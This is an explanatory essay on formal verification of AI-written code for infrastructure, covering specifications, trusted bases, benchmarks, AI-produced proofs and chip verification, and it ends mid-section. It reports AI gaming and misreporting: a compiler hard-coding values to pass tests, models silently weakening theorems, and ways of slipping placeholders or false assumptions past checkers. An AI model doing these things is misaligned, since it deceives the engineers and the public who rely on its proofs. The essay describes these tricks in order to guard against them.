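# Can formally verified AI-generated code be trusted in safety-critical infrastructure?

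## What does a proof about a program or a design establish?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program or design does what a precise description requires, in every case that the mathematical model covers. Builders of safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people, have been interested in it for decades. John Rushby (1993) explained its technical basis for the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA in *Formal Methods and Digital Systems Validation for Airborne Systems*. In infrastructure, it could apply to the controllers of pumps, railway signals and power grids, the chips inside those controllers, and arguably bridges and dams.

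For most of its history, formal verification took too much work for ordinary use. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the program that shares out a computer's memory and processor among its other programs), took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Large language models have reduced the work required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days, when a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The same models also write programs. A water company that buys a control program from an AI developer could soon expect a proof to come with it, and would then need to know exactly what the proof establishes.

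### Requirement, specification and program

Suppose a pump fills a water tank 300 cm deep, and the people who live below the tank need it never to overflow. This requirement is about water and involves no computer. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) places all such requirements in the "environment", his term for the part of the world the machine will interact with.

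The control program receives a number from a level sensor and sends an on or off command to the pump. It has no direct access to the water. A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must output for the inputs it receives. For the tank, it might require the command to the pump to be "off" whenever the sensor reading is 290 cm or more. The implementation is the program code that ought to meet the specification. For a chip, the implementation is a text describing how the stored bits change at each clock tick; for a structure, it is a set of dimensions and materials. The proof is the chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification.

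*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows how to get from a requirement to a specification, using the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that the number of people who enter never exceeds the number of coins paid. Software cannot enforce this directly, because the turnstile sends no signal when a visitor has gone in, and no program can make anybody insert a coin. The software can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Every visitor has to push the barrier before entering, the next visitor cannot push until the previous one is through, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these physical facts, a rule about when to lock is enough to keep entries from exceeding payments. Jackson and Zave therefore require that a specification mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings,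 constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. Unlike "the tank never overflows," the tank's rule about 290 cm meets all three conditions.

### Tests and proofs

A proof establishes a precisely stated property for every input that its assumptions cover (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*). Testing checks the program only on chosen inputs. If the tank program gives the right command at readings of 0, 150, 289, 290 and 310 cm, the tester knows those five results and infers the rest from a sense of how programs usually go wrong. That inference is good for a program this small, but it weakens quickly as programs grow. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years.

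A proof can cover every possible input by reasoning about the text of the program instead of running it. Suppose the tank program sends "off" if the reading is at least 290 and "on" otherwise. If the reading is at least 290, the program sends "off", as the specification requires. If the reading is below 290, the specification requires nothing. These two cases cover every reading. Programs that repeat a step also need induction. The prover looks for an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that each step preserves, so it is still true after any number of steps. Much of the work in real proofs is finding good invariants.

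A proof about "every input" covers only the inputs in the model. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leo de Moura describes a proof about zlib, a widely used compression library that Claude rewrote in Lean, the programming language and proof system de Moura created. The theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than 1,024³ bytes (roughly a gigabyte). It doesn't cover larger files. Other gaps can be harder to see than a size limit. Suppose the model of the tank program treats readings as ordinary whole numbers, but the real processor stores each reading in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255. A reading of 290 would wrap round to 34 and the pump would keep running, even though the proof about the model was valid.

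De Moura argues that proof also resists a kind of cheating that tests allow. Anthropic used parallel AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and the compiler contained hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite. Code can pass any fixed set of tests this way, whereas a theorem about all inputs covers the cases that tests miss. The argument is sound, but an AI can satisfy a loose specification as easily as a loose test. Tests also have one advantage over proof, because a test of the installed controller exercises the real compiler, processor and sensor, while a proof about the program code only assumes that these work correctly.

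### How the tools work

A model checker searches the states a design can reach for one that breaks a property. For the tank, a state might consist of the true level, the sensor reading and the pump command. The tool starts from the permitted initial states and computes every state one step away, then every new state one step from those. If it reaches a state in which the tank overflows, it prints the path that led there, called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the property holds throughout the model. Ten components with ten states each already give ten billion combinations, so engineers often have to simplify the model or limit the search. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, contrasts this search with proving that an operation keeps a rule true for every allowed input. Some tools do both, including Veil, which a group at the National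 University of Singapore built on top of Lean. Veil produces a counterexample when a property of a distributed system fails and a full proof when it holds. In one case the proof covers any number of connected computers, which no search of a fixed number could do.

An automatic constraint solver looks for values of a formula's unknowns that make the formula true. To verify a program, an engineer gives the solver a description of the program and the opposite of the desired property, for example that the command is "on" for some reading of 290 or more. Any values the solver finds reveal a bug. If it can show that no such values exist, the property holds. In the simplest solvers, known as SAT solvers, every unknown is either true or false. The solver fixes one unknown, works out what follows for the rest, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. SMT solvers such as Z3 add arithmetic and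 other theories. Solvers work without human guidance, but only on restricted classes of problem, and they can run for hours without an answer. They are also large programs that may contain errors. As a partial remedy, Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a SAT solver that reports no solution can supply a certificate for a separate checker to verify. De Moura, who helped to write Z3 before turning to Lean, complains that proofs relying on a solver's rules of thumb often break when somebody updates the solver or rewords the specification without changing its meaning.

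A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks proofs that a person or an AI has found. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. The software expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows by one of the fixed rules of the logic. The approach dates from Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn began in 1967. The main advantage of proof assistants is that users can state almost any property that mathematics can express. The drawback is that somebody has to find the proof, since Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Once the proof is finished, a computer can check it routinely. De Moura puts a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines, few enough for people to audit completely.

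Because checking a proof is separate from finding it, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote it. The kernel receives only the proof, and the author's competence or honesty has no bearing on whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Tan makes the same point about deterministic checkers of any kind, but adds that the verdict is only as strong as the soundness of the checker. If a language model writes an invalid step, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again with the error message, which uses some computing time. For this reason, Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. Checkers have had flaws, but few compared with the errors language models make.

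The largest demonstration so far comes from pure mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Their volunteers confirmed that the files compiled, ran several independent checkers over the proof, and used two tools to compare the proved theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on university computers. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, a second kernel written by other programmers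 found no errors, and the theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The volunteers could rely on a statement that was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it before this proof existed. A water company will not have that advantage, because nobody keeps a library of vetted statements about a particular town's tank. Somebody has to write them and work out how they relate to the water.

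### Zave and Jackson's condition

Everything the tank proof has established so far concerns a command on a wire. To get from there to the water, one needs facts about the sensor and the pump. An environment assumption is a statement about the world that a proof takes as given, and Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made such statements central to their account of requirements in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), the paper in which, as Zave describes it, their framework matured. Their condition is that the environment assumptions and the specification together must imply the requirement. Jackson writes it as

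E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce what stands on its right from what stands on its left. The deduction may use no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact that the argument needs has to appear in E, where somebody can examine it.

Jackson illustrates this with a lift. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and once the motor stops, the car coasts up another 8 inches. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor switches on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the car coasted 12 inches, the same software would leave it nearly four inches too high.

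The tank works in the same way. The specification is that the pump command is "off" whenever the reading is 290 cm or more. The environment assumptions are that the sensor errs by at most 5 cm, that the level rises by no more than 2 cm a second, and that the rise ends within 2 seconds of the stop command. In the worst case the sensor reads low by the full 5 cm, so that the true level is 295 cm when the reading reaches 290. Two more seconds of rising water add 4 cm:

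290 + 5 + (2 × 2) = 299 cm

The tank is 300 cm deep, so it does not overflow. Zave and Jackson's condition holds, with one centimetre to spare.

Now let the sensor age until its error reaches 8 cm:

290 + 8 + (2 × 2) = 302 cm

The tank can now overflow because a line in E has become false. The program has not changed, and the proof that it sends "off" at 290 cm is still valid; the kernel would accept it again. The same sum shows that the design tolerates a sensor error of at most 6 cm. Stopping the pump at 287 cm would bring the worst case back to 299 cm, but that is a new specification, so the program would need to be changed and proved again.

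The list left out the assumption that the program reacts the instant the reading reaches 290. If the program reads the sensor only once a second, the water can rise 2 cm before the program registers the change, and the peak becomes 301 even with a sensor accurate to 5 cm. Jackson urged engineers to write down the environment assumptions and go through them with people who know the equipment, in order to catch omissions like this one. A proof assistant can also help, because its kernel can check the deduction from E and S to R. That check would have exposed the missing assumption, provided that the model included time. A kernel cannot establish that the sensor in the tank is accurate to 5 cm, so someone has to measure its accuracy.

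### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice but that the proof does not cover. For the tank, it includes the kernel that accepted the proof, the compiler that turned the program into machine instructions, the processor that carries them out, the wiring, the pump's switch, and the environment assumptions. It also includes the match between the specification and what people wanted. For a bridge, it would include the strength of the delivered steel and the quality of the welding.

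*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives a much shorter list. If an AI writes a program with its proof, and a compiler that has been proved correct translates the program, the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Such compilers exist, and the best known is CompCert, for the language C. The list is right for the software, from specification to executable file, but infrastructure also requires trusting the processor and the sensor. Engineers can shrink the trusted base, as they do when they prove a compiler correct and no longer have to trust it.

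Sometimes the trusted base includes the link between the model that was proved correct and the program that runs. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of an executable model in Lean, then run the model and the production program on the same inputs and look for differences. The proofs cover only the model. The evidence that the production program behaves the same way comes from tests, which may be good but can still miss differences.

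### What people write and what AI writes

The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but how much people must still check depends on which parts AI wrote. In the most conservative arrangement, AI writes only the proof, and people supply the program and the property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives an example for programs, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. Because the proofs are about compiled code, the compiler need not be trusted. A reader of such a result can skip the proof but still needs to check the theorem, because language models sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so to make it easier to prove. The check that the Lean volunteers ran on the Riemann proof guards against this by comparing the proved theorem with a statement that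 the prover could not alter.

AI may also write both the program and the proof, while people control the specification. *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype from Microsoft Research and GitHub Next, the research group of the software-hosting company GitHub, works this way. A team reviews and approves a statement of what the software should do, an AI agent writes the program, and a tool called Verus checks the proof, with tests where no proof is possible. Reading every line of the program is no longer the main safeguard. The specification must instead cover everything people care about, because the AI is free to decide whatever it leaves open. The tank's specification falls short of this standard, since a program that never turned the pump on would satisfy it and leave the town without water. The zlib theorem has a similar gap. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without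 compressing anything, and the library's existing test suite ruled this out.

Finally, AI may write the specification as well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 turn an existing software kit into a formal model and look for faults. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and think the method is excellent for finding them. But they deny that it shows whether the program is correct, because the proof verifies only the model and specification that the AI wrote. An AI that takes the sensor's error to be 5 mm instead of 5 cm could repeat that mistake in the specification, program and proof, which would then agree with one another completely.

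The boundary between these last two arrangements is not sharp. Claude chose the size limit in the zlib theorem because it was enough to finish the proof, so even there a small part of the specification came from the AI. Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language and regards the loss of some subtleties as a manageable risk. Tan is more guarded, and points out that an organisation that approves a formal version of a requirement has recorded a decision but has not proved that the version is faithful. De Moura proposes that people and AI together write a slow program so simple that a reader can see it is right, and that the AI then prove that its fast program gives the same results. That should work well for compression or cryptography, where a computation defines the right answer. It helps less with the tank, because no simple program contains the sensor's true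 error.

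## How well can AI write programs together with their proofs?

Researchers have given language models two different tasks. In one, the model receives a formal specification and writes a new program together with a proof that the program meets it. In the other, the model proves something about an existing program written by people. A water company would need the first ability for a new tank controller and the second to find out whether its current software can crash. Models now do well at both tasks, but most of the new programs are short, and the proofs about large existing programs usually establish less than a buyer might assume.

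### The working loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named the first task "vericoding" in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from an ordinary-language description and nobody proves anything about it. In their procedure, the model receives a file containing a formal specification and fills in the missing program and proof. A script searches the new text for known ways of cheating, and the proof checker runs on the completed file. If both checks pass, the task is done. Otherwise the model gets its failed attempt back with the error messages and tries again, up to five times, or ten on the hardest set of problems.

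Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows what the model has to produce. This program finds the highest in a list of level readings:

```
method Highest(r: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires r.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < r.Length ==> r[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < r.Length && r[k] == m
{
  m := r[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < r.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= r.Length
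    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> r[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && r[k] == m
  {
    if r[i] > m { m := r[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The list must contain at least one reading, no reading may be higher than the result `m`, and `m` must be one of the readings. Without that last condition, a program that always returned a billion would meet the specification for any real tank's readings. The model wrote everything between the outer braces. The program goes through the list, keeping the highest reading so far in `m` and the number of readings checked in `i`. The `invariant` lines are conditions that hold before and after each pass through the loop: `i` has not run past the end of the list, `m` is at least as high as the first `i` readings, and `m` is one of them.

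Dafny uses an SMT solver to check whether the invariants hold before the loop starts, when `i` is 1 and `m` is the first reading, and whether each pass through the loop preserves them. The solver also checks whether the invariants imply the specification once the loop stops. At that point `i` equals the length of the list, so "the first `i` readings" means all of them, and both `ensures` lines follow.

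If the model omits the third invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it is still correct. Dafny relies only on the stated invariants to reason about a loop, and the other two allow `m` to be a number that appears nowhere in the list. The error message points to the second `ensures` line, and on its next attempt the model can add the missing invariant without changing the program. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but struggle with invariants and other proof steps.

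The script that looks for cheating is necessary because a model can get a file past the checker without proving anything. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny or Verus, a model can insert an instruction to assume something false, from which every statement follows. It could also replace the conditions after `ensures` with `true`, which any program satisfies. The simple remedies are to have the checker reject such placeholders and assumptions, and to prevent the model from editing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues also guarded against a model opening a comment in one hole and closing it in another, which would comment out the specification between them, but no model did this.

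### The vericoding benchmark

The benchmark, released in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They come from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of numerical libraries. In one typical task, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the output list to represent the sum of the two input numbers. Nine models, none specially trained for the job, attempted the tasks that passed quality checks.

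| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model | Arithmetic on very large numbers, at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 48.4% |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 4.8% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 12.9% |

The commonly cited figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. This is more reasonable than it looks because the proof checker can identify a good answer among the nine, which a customer could not do with ordinary programs. The customer can therefore get the higher rate by paying for nine models instead of one.

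Lean's low score has several causes. Dafny and Verus pass their questions to a solver, which does much of the reasoning with hints from the model. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself as a series of commands called tactics. A person writing Lean sees what remains to prove after every tactic, but these models saw it only when a whole attempt failed. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models have learned their Lean mostly from pure mathematics. The nine models together solved only 7.6% of one set of 603 Lean tasks because it used a very new feature. Without that set, Lean's rate would be about 33%.

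Verus also uses a solver, but its success rate is little more than half of Dafny's. Numbers in Dafny are normally integers of any size, whereas a Rust program stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a Verus proof has to show that none of them overflows. Overflow turned a reading of 290 into 34 in the tank program with one-byte storage. The score is therefore lower partly because a Verus proof covers more of what happens in a real controller. Verus is also a newer language with fewer examples for models to learn from, and the language model that translated specifications into Verus often mixed up mathematical and machine numbers.

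Some of the successes in the table did not solve the intended problem. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of the accepted solutions and found that about 9% met specifications that were too weak, and another 15% met specifications that had been mistranslated. The programs were also small, with most tasks needing fewer than 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often.

Newer models have since replaced the 2025 models in this test. Progress was already quick on an older set of 782 Dafny problems, where the model is given the program and only has to add the proof. The best model in June 2024 solved 68% of them. A little over a year later, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%, and the tested models together solved 96%.

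### Verina and VeriBench

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta developed Verina, a smaller benchmark of 189 Lean problems. Bursuc and colleagues included it in their collection, and their nine models together wrote verified programs for 25% of its specifications. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle, the company's system for mathematical reasoning, resolved 96.8% of the problems, but on a different task. Aristotle received both a program and a specification for each problem, and had to decide whether the program met the specification. It proved that 160 of the programs were correct and that 23 were not.

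The two results are not directly comparable, because Aristotle did not have to write the programs. But if programs are easy for models and proofs are hard, as Bursuc and colleagues observed, Aristotle did the harder part. Its 23 refutations are also useful because they exposed errors in the benchmark. In one problem, the program picks out the most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which 4 and 1 each appear twice, and the specification handled such ties wrongly. About one problem in eight contained a mismatch between program and specification, even though specialists had assembled the benchmark with care. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Harmonic has since moved on to C programs and hardware designs.

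Verina supplies the specification, but in *VeriBench*, from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, the agent starts with a Python program and must produce, in Lean, a translation of it, tests, a specification and theorems with their proofs. Some of the 884 tasks pair a vulnerable function with a safe one. In one pair, both functions copy data into a buffer, but only the safe one first checks that the data will fit. A theorem that only restates what the function returns would not distinguish them, so the reference answer includes a theorem that if the copy succeeds, the data fit in the buffer.

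The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, produced files that compiled on every task, but only about 24% of its theorems had a finished proof instead of a placeholder. It scored 0.10 out of 1 for covering the theorems in the reference answers, and no agent scored above 0.16. The coverage scores should be read with some caution because another language model assigned them, and when the benchmark's builders tested a model judge against human raters, the two agreed only moderately (a correlation of about 0.61). The reference answers also still contain some placeholders. Even so, the contrast with Aristotle's result is large. Early 2026 agents could produce Lean that looked finished but omitted most of what a human verifier would have wanted to know. Tolmach and Klaus observe the same shift in commercial work, where proofs have become easier to produce and the bottleneck is now writing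 specifications and choosing assumptions.

### The Anthropic and Theorem study

The study that Anthropic published in October 2026 with Theorem, a formal-methods company, avoided this bottleneck by taking its specifications from tests that people had already written. All 123 of its libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checking for crashes. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass it a string of bytes from the fuzzer, perhaps as a document to parse. Some of these programs also contain assertions about the result. The study proved a theorem about 239 of these test programs.

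A fuzz test has an implicit specification, which is that the program should finish without crashing whatever the bytes are. The fuzzer can check this for only one input at a time. The researchers converted it into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size, in roughly this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program runs to a normal exit

A normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion occurred, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Attackers can often exploit memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not.

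The theorem depends on a mathematical model of whatever the program runs on. The researchers compiled each test and its library into one self-contained file of instructions for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. Their model covered what these instructions do, how the Linux operating system responds when the program calls it, and a fixed amount of memory. It allowed only one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them against the theorems.

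Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the finished proofs total 180 million lines. Keles puts the whole project at a billion lines of Rocq, which may include work that Claude discarded. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a single proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Despite the proofs' length, people need to read only the theorem and the model of RISC-V and Linux.

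The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML documents. If a parser fails only when a certain 32-bit field holds one particular value, a random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure. Modern fuzzers improve the odds by favouring inputs that reach new parts of the program, but they can still miss bugs. But if even one input crashes the program, the theorem is false, and the attempt to prove it gets stuck at the step where the crash would happen.

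Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, so for some libraries the theorem is about a repaired version, not the one people had been running. The 239 entry points also include only the successes. Anthropic is releasing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. It is also releasing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with parts of the trusted base, and has invited outsiders to verify them.

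### What the no-crash theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish that a library gives the right answer. A decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square and then exited normally would satisfy the theorem, unless its fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. The theorem covers only the functions that the chosen test calls, and only in the way the test calls them. As OpenNET notes, it also leaves out faults that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads parts of itself from separate files, or when the hardware malfunctions.

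The theorem is also about RISC-V instructions. Most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code from the same source. The proof is still good evidence that the source is free of crashes, but users of that machine code again have to trust the compiler.

For the tank, a theorem of this kind would be useful but incomplete. It could show that no sequence of bytes from a damaged sensor makes the control program crash or corrupt its memory, which matters because a crashed controller might leave the pump running. But the theorem could also hold for a program that never switched the pump off. Somebody would also have to restate the property for a program that is never supposed to exit, because a fuzz test processes one input and stops, while a controller runs for years and carries information from one reading to the next.

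One proof in the study goes further. Claude proved that the Linux operating-system kernel's implementation of zlib, the compression method from the previous section, conforms to RFC 1950, the published document that defines the format. This theorem is about what an existing program should do, and Claude could prove it because a precise definition of the right behaviour already existed.

### The cost compared with seL4

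EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks, but that is elapsed time and leaves out the computing bill and the preparation. The 20 person-years spent on seL4 come to about 435 lines of program code per person per year. If all fifteen people who signed the study had worked on it full time for four weeks, the human labour would come to a little over one person-year, for 239 theorems instead of one. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the human effort per program would have fallen greatly.

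But the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the operating-system kernel does what its specification requires on every call, which includes not crashing. They also had to write that specification, and they designed the program with the proof in mind. The no-crash property is much weaker, the same for every library, and available from existing tests. A fair comparison would require an AI to prove the full behaviour of something like seL4 from scratch.

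The proofs have become longer relative to the code. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of C. Claude's has about 33 for each machine instruction, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions. This hardly matters while a computer writes and checks the proofs. It could matter when somebody changes the program and 600,000 lines of proof need repair, although an AI that took days to write a proof may also fix it quickly.

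### Stronger properties of existing programs

Three weeks after Anthropic's study, a team at Google proved stronger properties of another human-written program, libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). They proved, among other things, that the two parties can be sure of each other's identity and that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to unmodified code in the machine language of 64-bit Arm processors.

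The work was divided roughly as a careful buyer would want. One AI agent drafted the specifications with human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust. At 50 lines to a page, those 26,000 lines would fill more than 500 pages, so a wrong assumption in them could still be hard to find.

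In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The project combined frontier AI models with expert guidance. The x86 instruction set, which most servers use, is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Once a formal model of it exists, engineers can reuse that model for programs in any language, since all of them end up as machine instructions.

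### New programs beyond the benchmarks

There is less evidence about new AI-written programs of realistic size, and it comes mainly from fields where someone had already defined the right answer. One example is the zlib library that Claude rewrote in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified zlib later exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support software the program runs on.

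In a larger case from the Anthropic study, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave. Python has no official formal description, so the proof alone could not show that the interpreter runs Python correctly. To test this, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs. OpenNET reports that these differences were known edge cases. This test would not be possible for a new tank controller, because there would be no older program to compare it with.

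zkSecurity, a company that works on the security of cryptographic software, describes on its research blog an experiment that goes further and removes more intermediate layers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs in a loop and writes RISC-V assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, along with Lean proofs that the code is correct. Because the code isn't written in C or Rust, users don't have to trust a compiler for those languages. The intended programs run inside systems that issue a cryptographic certificate for each computation. When such a program has a bug, outsiders see only the certificate's numbers and may be unable to work out what went wrong. An undetected mistake in these systems is unusually damaging, which is a good reason to require a proof before the program runs.

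## How is a chip design proved correct, and what can AI do in that work?

A proof about machine code assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes. Chip makers adopted formal proof earlier than most software companies, largely because they cannot repair a wrong circuit after manufacture, although they can sometimes work around a processor fault with a software update. Engineers can also reconfigure an FPGA, a kind of chip common in industrial control, after installing it. A single tape-out, the step that sends a finished design to the factory, can cost tens of millions of dollars, and verification often takes more than half of a chip's budget, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

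### The Pentium fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made division errors. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong. After public criticism, it offered to replace any affected chip and took a $475 million charge.

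The Pentium calculated a quotient one digit at a time, using digits from −2 to 2. At each step it multiplied the remainder by 4, looked up the next digit in a table, and subtracted that digit times the divisor. The method works as long as the remainder stays within two-thirds of the divisor, positive or negative. Suppose the divisor is 3 and the remainder has reached the limit of 2. Multiplying by 4 gives 8, and the digit 2 brings the remainder back to 8 − 6 = 2. In the Pentium's table, five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. With a 0, the remainder stays at 8. The next step multiplies it to 32, and even the largest digit reduces it only to 26, so the later digits cannot correct the error.

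A billion random test divisions would have had about a 90% chance of missing this fault. A proof would instead use the limit on the remainder as an invariant and check that every table entry preserves it. The table needed only 1,066 entries, so a computer could have checked them quickly and found the five bad ones.

Intel went on to use proof more widely, and proof replaced much of the usual simulation for the execution engine, which carries out the arithmetic and logic of the processor's internal instructions. Roope Kaivola and colleagues described the work in "Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation" (2009). The team ran the engine's design with symbols in place of zeros and ones, so that each output was a formula instead of a number, and compared the formulas with the correct ones. One such run covers every value the symbols can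 take. The project took about 20 person-years, as much as seL4. The proofs covered the results of instructions but not their timing, which attackers later exploited in Spectre.

### From description to layout

Engineers usually write a register-transfer description of the chip in the language Verilog. A synthesis tool turns it into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce a layout. As van Driel and Post explain in *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, a layout file contains only shapes sorted into layers, and engineers need the factory's documentation to tell which layers are metal and which are silicon. Errors can enter at each stage, and engineers use different checks to find them.

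| Stage | What the file contains | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Register-transfer description | How stored bits change at each clock tick | Property proof: does the design satisfy its assertions? |
| Gate list | Logic gates and their connections | Equivalence checking against the register-transfer description |
| Layout | Shapes on each layer of the chip | Design-rule checking of the shapes, and comparison of the circuit they form with the gate list |

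Equivalence checking shows that two circuits behave identically. The tool pairs each stored bit in the description with its counterpart in the gate list, then checks whether any combination of inputs and stored values would make the two bits differ on the next tick. Suppose the description contains `a && (b || c)` and the synthesis tool has built gates for `(a && b) || (a && c)`. The two expressions give the same result for all eight combinations of the three inputs. For hundreds of inputs, a SAT solver searches for a combination that gives different results. If it finds none for any pair of bits or any output, and both circuits start in the same state, they will always behave identically. If a designer has moved the stored bits, for instance to make the chip faster, they no longer pair up, and the tool has to compare behaviour over several ticks.

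Any property proved about the description then also holds for the gates. But equivalence checking cannot show that the description is correct. If the description contained a division table with five wrong entries, the gates would contain the same errors.

Design-rule checking uses measurement rather than logic. A program measures every shape in the layout against the factory's rules, such as how wide a wire must be and how far it must be from the next. Another program works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the gate list. Van Driel and Post did the first of these two steps, recovering a circuit from its layout alone, to solve a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. Timing, electrical noise and ageing need separate analysis.

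### Two assertions about an arbiter

Suppose the chip in the tank's controller has one memory and two circuits that write to it. Circuit 0 stores level readings, and circuit 1 stores messages from the operators. If both write on the same tick, they may corrupt a reading, so an arbiter decides which of them can go ahead. In this simple version, `r0` and `r1` are the requests, and `g0` and `g1` are the grants:

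```
module arbiter(input clk, input rst, input r0, input r1,
               output g0, output g1);
  reg t0, t1;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) begin t0 <= 1;  t1 <= 0;  end
    else     begin t0 <= t1; t1 <= t0; end
  assign g0 = r0 && t0;
  assign g1 = r1 && t1;
endmodule
```

The stored bits `t0` and `t1` record whose turn it is. Circuit 0 has the first turn after a reset, and the two bits swap values on every tick. A circuit receives a grant if it has made a request and has the current turn. Alternating turns wastes time when only one circuit is busy, but it makes the arbiter easy to check by hand.

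An engineer might write these assertions:

```
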